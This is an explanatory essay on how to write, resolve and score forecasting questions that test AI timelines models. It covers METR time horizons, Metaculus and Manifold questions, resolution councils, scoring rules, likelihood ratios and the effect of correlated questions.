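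> Will METR publish, by 30 June 2028, an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for an AI system released before 1 January 2028? The question resolves according to METR's time horizon 1.1 for as long as METR reports it, and according to its successor after that. A published lower limit of 40 hours or more counts as Yes. If METR publishes no horizon for any system released in the second half of 2027, the question is void unless an earlier system has already reached the threshold.

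Anyone can easily check the answer, and a timelines model that simulates time horizons can give a probability for it. But a system with a 40-hour horizon would still be far from a superhuman coder. In the same update, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thinks is needed for a related milestone from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. One working year is 2,000 hours, fifty times the threshold in the draft. His change removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his doubling time, without any change in the measured trend. The METR question can test that trend, but not whether one year is the right requirement. It also leaves out systems that companies keep private.

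### A precise proxy and a vague target

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. A narrow proxy makes a question easier to answer but may measure something other than what the model predicts. Two long-running Metaculus questions show how this can happen.

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) asks when an AI will solve more than 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try. Its wording resembles that of APPS, which has introductory, interview and competition problems. The threshold and the single attempt make the question a precise proxy for programming skill. It opened in June 2021 and closes in June 2081. The median forecast was 28 February 2027 in February 2025, 5 April 2027 in July, and 26 May 2027 in October, when the question was still open.

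The median moved three months later during 2025, the same year Metaculus recorded an AI's gold-medal performance at the programming olympiad. By October, forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 27 September 2025, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their forecasts. Others may have thought an AI had met the standard but nobody had yet published or recorded the necessary result. In either case, the median is a poor guide to when AI will become good at programming, because it depends partly on whether anyone still cares to run the right test.

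Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a much broader target, so its writer combined four proxies. A single AI system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
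- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

People have disagreed about which condition would take longest. In May 2023, the LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that it would be the Turing test, because it was the only condition that pitted the AI against people trying to defeat it. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* later named the Atari game as the main obstacle, and said the question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020. In February 2026, Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, considered several of the milestones already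 met.

In September 2025 the 1,675 forecasters had a median of 16 April 2027, with half of their probability between January 2026 and May 2030. That median might mean that one important ability was still missing, or that few developers wanted to teach a general-purpose system an old video game under these conditions. The Atari game had once been a serious research target, and Metaculus user Anthony (2017) asked about it on its own in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* The SAT condition is also dated, because a company that trains its models on much of the public web would struggle to show that the data contained fewer than ten SAT exams.

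Requiring several tests at once makes a false Yes less likely, because a system that is good at only one thing will fail the other tests. It also makes a false No more likely, because one neglected test can delay a Yes long after an AI has the ability. Suppose a question requires four tests, an AI can pass them all, and each has an independent 90% chance of being run properly and published within a year. The chance that all four results appear in that year is 0.9^4, or 66%.

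Sempere recommends several overlapping questions instead, each resolved separately. His colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different definitions of human-level AGI. A platform could ask about all five and combine the results into an index. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, developed this approach in its report *Future Indices*. One neglected test would then affect only part of the index. But somebody has to write and resolve more questions and decide how much weight each definition deserves, and forecasters may find near-duplicates dull.

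Wording cannot settle how well a proxy represents the target. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree about this, so both could agree that the METR question is perfectly worded and still draw different conclusions from a Yes resolution.

### Unclear cases and loopholes

Even careful criteria need someone to interpret them. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the creator promised to resolve the market to Yes if industry experts agreed that an AI had met Metaculus' definition. One trader refused to bet on that basis, arguing that industry experts were biased and that the creator should define the standard instead. The rules did not specify which experts counted, how many had to agree, or how they would be asked.

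A Manifold question about the first general AI system has better rules. It can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. A single missing test therefore can't keep the question open forever, but the easiest condition to meet becomes the standard. The developers might make their statement long before anyone demonstrates the system.

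A prediction can also be ambiguous to the person who made it. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AIs would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of theorems, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it she found the answer less clear. The phrase "be able to" can cause this kind of ambiguity, because a strong enough proof might show the ability at once, while a journal may take more than a year to accept the paper.

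An event can meet a question's criteria without being what the writer had in mind. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small market on Manifold, pays out on Yes if Metaculus declares that general AI has arrived but the market's creator doesn't consider the system truly general. Traders give this a 76% chance. Metaculus has tried to guard against one such loophole. According to a copy of its criteria on Longterm Wiki, a general AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with skilled and hostile judges, and Metaculus administrators must consider the test well designed.

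That safeguard gives administrators discretion, so a forecaster who understands AI well may still lose points by misjudging how they will read a sentence. Scott Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The question writer can reduce this risk by explaining the question's purpose as well as the rule, and by giving examples of borderline cases.

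The second version of the superhuman-coder question relies on the developer's word:

> Will a leading AI company publicly state, before 1 January 2028, that it has an AI system able to do any coding task that its best engineer could do in 2025? The company must say that the system is at least as reliable as that engineer, works at least 30 times as fast, and costs no more to run than the engineer's salary for the same working time.

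The cost and reliability conditions follow a definition from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* quotes. The institute compared AI with human professionals as they were in 2025. A fixed year matters because companies can reorganise work to suit AI, so "any coding task" might otherwise mean something different by 2027. Sempere gives the example of a restaurant owner who designs the menu around what machines can do, instead of automating an existing restaurant.

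This version covers systems that the company hasn't released, and it could resolve on the day of an announcement. But companies have reasons to exaggerate before raising money and to keep quiet when secrecy gives them an advantage. Vague announcements are also common. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society notes that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The conditions in the draft would exclude such remarks, but they might also exclude a true announcement that mentioned only speed. Even a Yes would not establish that the company's claim was right.

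### Quantities known only inside companies

Several timelines models depend on how much AI systems speed up AI research. To measure this, a company would have to compare its progress with what the same staff would have achieved without AI, and even the company may not know how large the speedup is. Outsiders have even less information and can only estimate the effect, as METR did in November 2026.

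The AI Futures Project's newer milestone, the Automated Coder, has the same difficulty. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition compares AI with human engineers directly, without a benchmark. But no company is likely to face that choice, and managers who did might not reveal their preference.

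The share of code that AI writes is easier to observe than AI's effect on research speed, but even an exact figure would not show that effect, because engineers may ask AI to write large amounts of code that they would never have written themselves. The share is also hard to define. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as missed a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Forecasters making such a prediction need to specify whose code counts and whether to include lines that an engineer later rewrites or deletes.

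Secrecy makes it especially hard to justify a No. If nobody reports a major public event, it almost certainly didn't happen, but a lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a company has no secret system in its data centre. A question writer can avoid this problem by asking what a company will publish, as in the second draft, or by appointing people who are allowed to see private evidence.

### Resolution councils

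Mathers and colleagues wrote many of their questions to rely on a "resolution council", a group that would give its best judgement where no public source settles the matter. For instance, the council would estimate the computation used in the largest training run and how much the Chinese government spends on training AI, since China probably won't publish a figure.

A council can also answer hypothetical questions. For the weakly general AI question, experts could judge whether a competent team using existing methods would almost certainly pass the Atari test if it tried. The answer would then depend less on whether anyone was interested in the game.

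But the judgement takes time. Mathers and colleagues warn that even with their definition of automated labour, a question might need a small research project to resolve. They would compare the human hours spent on various products and services in 2023 with the hours needed later for the same output or a close substitute. By similar reasoning, they suggest that perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated, since people now write their own emails instead of dictating letters. A council would need to make this kind of estimate for the whole economy.

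The organisers of an earlier council for AI questions expected each member to spend one hour evaluating a batch of questions, two hours settling the answers, and the equivalent of two to six hours on overhead. That is five to nine hours each, or 25 to 45 hours for five members. The organisers planned to pay only a symbolic fee. A serious investigation of a company's internal systems would take far longer and need the company's cooperation.

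The third version of the superhuman-coder question uses such a council:

> Did any company have a superhuman coder, as Lifland and Jurkovic define it, on 31 December 2027? Five judges, named before forecasting opens, will consider public and confidential evidence, and each will give a probability on 1 July 2028 that the answer is Yes. The question resolves Yes if their median is at least 90%, No if it is at most 10%, and is void otherwise.

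A question resolved by a panel of five judges comes closest to the model's claim. The judges can ignore an empty announcement, recognise a system that no benchmark measures properly, and consider evidence that a company would never publish. But they may not see enough to reach the 90% confidence needed to resolve the question either way. A 50% threshold would always produce an answer, but that answer might be little better than a guess. Forecasters must also predict the judges' opinions, and a modeller who dislikes the verdict can blame the judges, so supporters and critics of the model should both approve the panel before they know the result.

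Metaculus later developed part of Arb Research's list for its Future of AI series, according to its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mathers and colleagues had expected fewer of their questions to suit Metaculus than Manifold, because Metaculus requires more explicit and rigorous criteria.

### How often questions fail

Even professional writers sometimes produce questions that nobody can resolve fairly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. The FutureSearch team wanted to find out whether AI systems could write questions at least as reliably.

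The researchers started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500 share index. AI agents with web access proposed one to seven rough questions from each text, 14,073 in all, and then added detailed resolution criteria. Other agents rated each question on its quality, the clarity of its wording, and whether an agent could later find the answer. The researchers kept only questions with the highest rating on all three. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

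These questions were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In January 2026, AI agents looked up the answers, and an expert forecaster carefully checked a random sample of 100 questions. The expert concluded that three should have been annulled. If every annulment rate is equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate is (3 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The interval includes the Metaculus rate, so the sample doesn't firmly establish that the automated questions were better.

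All three failures came from missing data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped officials from collecting the figures. In the other two, the named source didn't publish the required information at all. A writer can prevent this second kind of failure by looking up the latest value before the question opens and saving a copy of the page.

The AI agents that resolved the full set annulled five of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%. In the checked sample of 100, they gave a Yes or No to two of the three questions that should have been annulled, and they got two other answers wrong. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the resolver is careless. A person needed an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully, even with AI assistance, or about 22 hours for the whole sample.

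Questions that test timelines models will probably fail more often than those of Bosse and colleagues, which covered subjects such as court cases, economic statistics and government decisions and ran for no more than about three months. A question about AI in 2027 could fail because benchmarks or products change, or because companies become more secretive. Even at the Metaculus rate of 8%, a modeller who registers 20 questions has an 81% chance that at least one will fail, assuming failures are independent.

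Annulling questions could make the test unfair, rather than just weaker, if the losses aren't random. METR could stop publishing exact time horizons because new systems have outgrown its tasks, and a company could stop describing its systems because they have become too valuable. Both are more likely if AI advances quickly, so if the affected questions are annulled, the remaining questions will make progress look slower than it was, and models that predicted slow progress will score too well.

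## How much the answers can tell

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the answer and the probability the model gave it into a score. That score means little until a researcher compares it with the score another forecast would have received. A long list of good scores may also be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score is the simplest rule for a yes-or-no question:

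Brier score = (p − y)²

The score for a question is (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave to Yes, and y is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an AI will reach a time horizon of 40 hours by some date. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and researchers average the scores over many questions.

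The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A 70% forecast of Yes scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 after a Yes and ln 0.3 = −1.20 after a No. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that honest forecasts get the best expected score. A rule can look sensible and lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who knows that a die is fair and must give a probability for rolling a six. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest 17% would earn 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% would earn 0.80. With the log score, the honest forecast averages −0.45 and the dishonest one −0.54.

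The two rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right, and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. If a model runs a thousand simulations and an event occurs in none of them, the model's probability for that event is zero. Its log score is then minus infinity if the event happens, even though more simulations might have given it a small probability. A modeller can avoid this by registering a minimum probability, such as the 0.1% that Metaculus uses.

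Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that when some answers are recorded wrongly, avoiding extreme probabilities can improve a forecaster's score. For example, if administrators record 4% of answers wrongly, a forecaster who is certain that the true answer is Yes can expect an average log score of −0.28 by entering 99.9% and a better score of −0.17 by entering 96%.

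For a question about a number or a date, researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives to a result of x or less, and let y be the actual result:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

The term 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if the result was x or less, and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a time horizon a 25% chance of being 4 hours, 50% of being 8 hours and 25% of being 16 hours, and we measure distance in doublings. If the horizon turns out to be 16 hours, the model's error is 0.25 for thresholds between 4 and 8 hours and 0.75 for thresholds between 8 and 16, because those are the chances it gave to the horizon being below them. The score is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 doublings. If the horizon is 8 hours, the error is 0.25 in both ranges and the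 score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The CRPS of a single-number prediction is the size of its error, so a model that predicted exactly 8 hours would score 0 if it was right and 1 if the answer was 16.

For numeric questions, the log score uses the height of the model's probability curve at the actual result instead of a probability. It ignores the rest of the curve, so a model that put nearly all its probability on 15 hours could score very badly when the answer is 16. The CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the actual result.

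### Something to beat

Metaculus once reviewed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and random guesses average 0.33. A score that looks mediocre next to these can still come from good forecasts, because some events are hard for anyone to predict. Even a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would expect a score worse than 0.207 on questions where that probability was between 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

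An average score also depends heavily on which questions the researcher included. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the coin tosses has an average Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster has no special knowledge of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses, where chance would give 0.25. The second forecaster's average is about 0.10, which is better, although the first one's achievement is arguably more impressive.

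Comparing two forecasts on the same questions removes much of this difficulty. Metaculus does this with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability, so an 80% forecast scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everybody else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Metaculus averages both scores over the time the question is open, which disadvantages a model whose forecast is fixed on the opening day against people who keep updating theirs. A "spot" score, which counts only the forecasts standing at one moment, gives a fairer comparison.

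A forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely is easy to beat on average, as Metaculus acknowledges, but on a single question the worse forecast can score better. Peter Muehlbacher, who worked as a research scientist at Metaculus, uses the sum of two dice as an example. Someone who knows the exact probabilities will outscore someone who treats the eleven possible sums as equally likely only two times in three. The rest of the time, the dice show a sum such as 2 or 11, to which the second person gave a higher probability.

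For AI progress, "no change" and "the trend continues" are more useful baselines. The second is harder to define than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the year's longest 50% time horizon had a median of 24 hours, when the record was about 5. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she later worked out what the trend would have implied:

| Baseline | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
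|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 5 hours |
| Trend of 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| Trend of 2025 alone | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median would be closer than all four baselines if the answer were 25 hours, but both of the faster trends would be closer if it were 50 hours. Someone who chose the baseline after seeing the answer could make her forecast look good or bad, so a modeller should register the baseline along with the forecast. The baseline also needs a probability distribution, because a trend line alone has no log score. The modeller could base that distribution on how far the same extrapolation missed in earlier years.

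### The likelihood ratio

When two models predict the same quantity, a researcher can use the likelihood ratio to see which one the result supports. This ratio is the probability the first model gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the second model gave to it. A ratio of 3 means the outcome was three times as likely under the first model. For numeric questions, the ratio uses the heights of the two probability curves at the observed value instead.

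Suppose the time horizon starts at 1 hour. Model A predicts that it will double every 4 months, and model B every 7 months. After 12 months, A expects three doublings, or 8 hours, and B expects 1.7 doublings, or 3.3 hours. Neither is certain. Each has a bell curve on a scale of doublings, with a spread (standard deviation) of one doubling. METR then measures 6 hours, or 2.58 doublings. That is 0.42 spreads below A's prediction and 0.87 spreads above B's. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio is:

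likelihood ratio = e^((0.87² − 0.42²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.3

After 24 months the predictions have moved further apart, and the spread has grown to 1.5 doublings. This time METR measures 45 hours:

| | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| A's median | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| B's median | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Spread of each forecast | 1 doubling | 1.5 doublings |
| Observed | 6 hours | 45 hours |
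| Height of A's curve | 0.366 | 0.251 |
| Height of B's curve | 0.273 | 0.103 |
| Likelihood ratio for A | 1.3 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

The second result is only modest evidence for A. B's median was too low by a factor of four, but B had given a fair amount of probability to horizons that long. A reader who considered only these two models, and began by thinking them equally plausible, should now give A a 71% chance. One who began by favouring B by 10 to 1 should still favour it by about 4 to 1.

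The horizon after 24 months already includes the first year's growth, so multiplying the two ratios, which would put A ahead by 3.3 to 1, counts that growth twice. If errors in the two years are independent, the second year's growth alone favours A by 1.8 to 1, and the two years together favour it by 2.4 to 1. The early reading adds almost nothing once the later one is available.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between the two models' log scores, which is 0.29 after 12 months. The Brier score and the CRPS have no such simple relation to the likelihood ratio. A researcher who wants to know how much a result should change someone's opinion of the two models therefore has reason to prefer the log score, despite its harshness.

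### Where the rivals disagree

Even if METR had measured exactly 64 hours after 24 months, matching A's median, the result would have favoured A by only 4.3 to 1, because the two models' medians were just 1.7 spreads apart. When two bell curves have equal widths and their medians are d spreads apart, a result exactly at one model's median favours that model by e^(d²/2) to 1. This ratio is only 1.1 to 1 when the medians are half a spread apart, and it reaches 10 to 1 when they are about 2.1 spreads apart. Researchers should therefore choose questions on which the models' medians differ by more than one spread.

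A later test is often more informative, but that depends on why the models are uncertain. In the example, the gap between the models doubled in the second year while the spread grew by only 50%. If the main uncertainty in each model had been the growth rate, the spread would have doubled too, and the later test would have been no more informative than the earlier one.

Part of the spread comes from measurement error, which better model equations cannot remove. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR reported that its error bars had historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, but were wider for recent systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's writer had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Measured in doublings, the confidence interval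 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9, so measurement error alone could account for most of the one-doubling spread in the example.

For a yes-or-no question, the choice of threshold matters just as much. Suppose a platform asks whether the horizon will be at least 2 hours in 24 months' time. Model A assigns this a probability of more than 99.9% and model B assigns it 95%, so a Yes favours A by less than 1.1 to 1. If the threshold is instead 26 hours, roughly halfway between the two models' medians on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities of a Yes are 81% under A and 20% under B. A Yes then favours A by about 4 to 1, and a No favours B by about the same ratio.

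This ratio is higher than the 2.4 to 1 from the measurement of 45 hours, even though 45 hours would resolve the question to Yes. A Yes alone could also mean 100 or 200 hours, which would support A much more strongly. When METR has published a number, researchers should calculate the ratio from that number, even if the platform asked only about a threshold.

### Why many questions may count as few

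A single question provides little evidence, so the natural remedy is to ask many. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated one forecaster who knew the true probability of every event and others who made random errors of various sizes. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test found a significant difference less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with errors half as large did so about 24% of the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than a thousand hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

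The simulations assumed that the questions were independent. Questions about AI progress in the same year usually aren't, because one unexpectedly good training method could raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks. Suppose there are n questions, and that the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n times the variance of a single outcome. With independent questions it would be 1 ÷ n times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be as informative:

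effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 16 questions count as about 1.9 independent questions (16 ÷ 8.5). Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. If the correlation were only 0.1, the same 16 questions would count as 6.4.

Correlation between the questions can greatly reduce a likelihood ratio. Suppose each of the 16 results favours model A by 1.3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.3^16, or about 67 to 1, which would persuade most people. But if both models have bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between the questions, the correct ratio is 1.3^1.9, or about 1.6 to 1.

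Forecasting tournaments have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues consider someone in September 2024 predicting political and economic events of 2025, many of which depended on who would win the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners. A forecaster who assumed one winner and made every prediction fit would have had a good chance of coming first and an equally good chance of doing very badly. Likewise, if twenty timelines modellers each bet on a different speed of AI progress, one of them will get a whole year's questions right, partly by luck.

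*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, treats all questions as independent and acknowledges that this may lead to too much confidence that one system is better than another. It expects the effect to be small because its questions cover many subjects. A set of questions designed to test a timelines model lacks this variety. Metaculus addresses the problem in its tournaments by giving less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

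If a model runs simulations, the modeller can count the simulated futures that match the whole pattern of answers, which is more exact than multiplying separate probabilities. If the pattern appears in 120 of A's 10,000 runs and in 60 of B's, the ratio is 2 to 1, however many questions there were. This method accounts for the correlations between answers, at least to the extent that the model represents them correctly. This is a good reason to archive the individual runs as well as the summary.

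Spreading the questions over different parts of a model and different years also helps. Chip production, company revenue and time horizons all depend on the general pace of AI development, but they are less closely related to one another than three coding benchmarks are. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that one big event affects only one of them.

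Results within a single test suite are also correlated. METR said in March 2026 that its suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families, with up to 20 fairly similar tasks in each family. An AI that can do one task in a family can probably do several others, so the suite provides less independent information than 230 unrelated tasks would. Two forecasting questions that both use the suite will also share any error in it.

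### When a surprise refutes a model

A modeller can reduce the risk of an embarrassing result by making the forecast very wide. Suppose two models both have a median of 8 hours, but the narrow one has a standard deviation of one doubling and the wide one has a standard deviation of three. The wide model's 95% interval runs from 8 minutes to about 470 hours, so hardly any result could count as a failure. But the wide model scores poorly when the median is right, because a result of 8 hours is three times as likely under the narrow model. The wide model does better only if the result differs from 8 hours by more than a factor of three. If it differs by a factor of eight, the result is 18 times as likely under the wide model.

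Checking only whether forecasts are calibrated would miss this difference. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, about 10% of the events they consider 10% likely happen. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope will be perfectly calibrated. A better-informed person gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the favourites wins. The second person looks worse on calibration, because one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten, but they gave the actual pope ten times the probability that the first person did.

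A low probability does not refute a model by itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) reported a pace of progress to which even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given a probability of less than 4%. How strongly this counts against the model depends on the probabilities that rival models gave the same result. If a rival had given it 40%, the evidence would favour the rival by at least 10 to 1. If every rival had given it less than 1%, the evidence would favour a model that gave it 3%, but it would mainly show that all the models were missing something. The number of questions also matters, because with 20 independent questions even an accurate model has a 56% chance of at least one result to which it gave 4% or less.

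When a model does badly against a rival, its central idea may still be right. Model A's forecast depends not only on its doubling time but also on what philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions. It assumes that the horizon was 1 hour at the start, that METR can measure long tasks as accurately as short ones, and that companies release their best systems promptly. A result that contradicts the forecast shows that the doubling time or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

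Time horizons depend on substantial auxiliary assumptions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon is a prediction from test results, and it depends on how long people need for each task. When Cotra wrote her post in March 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. That month METR corrected a bug in its modelling, which reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The change to version 1.1 of the test suite had a similarly modest effect. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, and the new figures were mostly within the old confidence intervals.

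In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. Counting the failed attempts as well would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. In the example, that could turn 45 hours into 20, and the evidence would then favour B by 1.6 to 1. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the measurements equally cancels out in comparisons between them. A question about growth between two measurements is therefore safer than a question about the level of one, provided that METR uses the same method for both. ErnestScribbler could not rule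 out that METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the measured growth as well.

The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises more regularly beyond that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that extrapolates from a rapid rise between 2 and 30 minutes could predict too fast a rise afterwards, even if underlying ability kept improving at a constant rate.

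These questions matter more as AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are advancing rapidly and getting harder to measure. If METR introduces harder tasks to keep up, anyone who scores an old forecast against the new results must assume that the old and new tasks are comparable.

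A modeller can calculate how much a miss should lower her confidence in each of her assumptions. Suppose she is 90% confident in her growth equation and 80% confident in the measurements, and treats the two as independent. The horizon then turns out to be very low, which she had given a 5% chance if both were right and a 50% chance if either was wrong. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the equation should fall from 90% to 72%, and her confidence in the measurements from 80% to 43%. It is reasonable that the assumption she trusted less takes the larger drop, but it is also convenient for her, because she could blame the measurements after every miss and never count a result against the equation.

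To prevent this, she can list the auxiliary assumptions when she registers the forecast, give each a probability, and say how to check it separately. If she suspects that METR's long tasks are unusually hard, for example, another organisation could time skilled people on them. If those times roughly match METR's estimates, she can no longer blame the tasks, and the miss counts more heavily against the growth equation.

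## Crowd forecasts before the answer is known

Someone who registers a model's forecast in spring may have to wait until the new year to test it. Meanwhile, they can compare it with other people's forecasts on the platform, which may differ. In April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours. A simple model in which the horizon doubles every four months, the rate Kokotajlo had estimated early that year, gives 6.4 hours for the end of 2026. The median forecast from a panel of AI experts on the same question was 3.4 hours.

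Such a gap counts against the model only if crowds forecast accurately in general, they forecast AI accurately, and this crowd reached its forecast independently of the model.

### How much a gap can mean

Even if all three premises hold, two good forecasts can differ by chance. The simple model's forecast is 2.1 doublings by the end of the year and the experts' is 1.2, a gap of 0.9. If each forecast typically misses by one doubling and the errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 doublings, so a gap of 0.9 is not unusual.

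A researcher who only wants the best available forecast can average the two. If neither leans consistently in one direction, the best weights depend on their typical errors, σ_model and σ_crowd:

weight on the crowd = σ_model² ÷ (σ_model² + σ_crowd²)

If the crowd's errors are as large as the model's, the crowd gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 4.7 hours. If they are twice as large, the crowd gets a fifth of the weight and the combined forecast is 5.6 hours. The choice between these weights depends on the crowd's track record. Neither average can be used to test the model, because both include the crowd's estimate.

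### Accuracy in general

Crowds do well on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and its usual prompts include the crowd's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, with that probability. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the probability in their prompt, and none was significantly more accurate. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 on these questions without the crowd's probability and 68.1 with it. Copying it would have scored 70.9.

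However, the crowd's probability was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on about half of these questions. Crowds score well on such questions because the answer is already nearly clear. Informed people disagree on the questions that are useful for testing a timelines model, so this record is weaker evidence of how well crowds forecast those.

### Metaculus's early record on AI

The Metaculus review described in the previous section covered 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. It also covered 88 questions about dates and quantities, on which 1,114 users had made 13,683 predictions. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the CRPS, on which lower scores are better. The community prediction averaged 0.096, which was 44% better than the 0.172 that a flat distribution over the range would have scored. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's score was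 17% better than forecasting 50% every time. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the date and quantity questions, the community did as badly as the flat distribution less than 0.1% of the time.

At the time, Metaculus also published a second combined forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records and moved the forecast toward the extremes. It did better than the community prediction on yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207, but slightly worse on dates and quantities, where it scored 0.103. On the AI questions that went worst, the community was already overconfident, so moving its forecast further toward the extremes increased the error.

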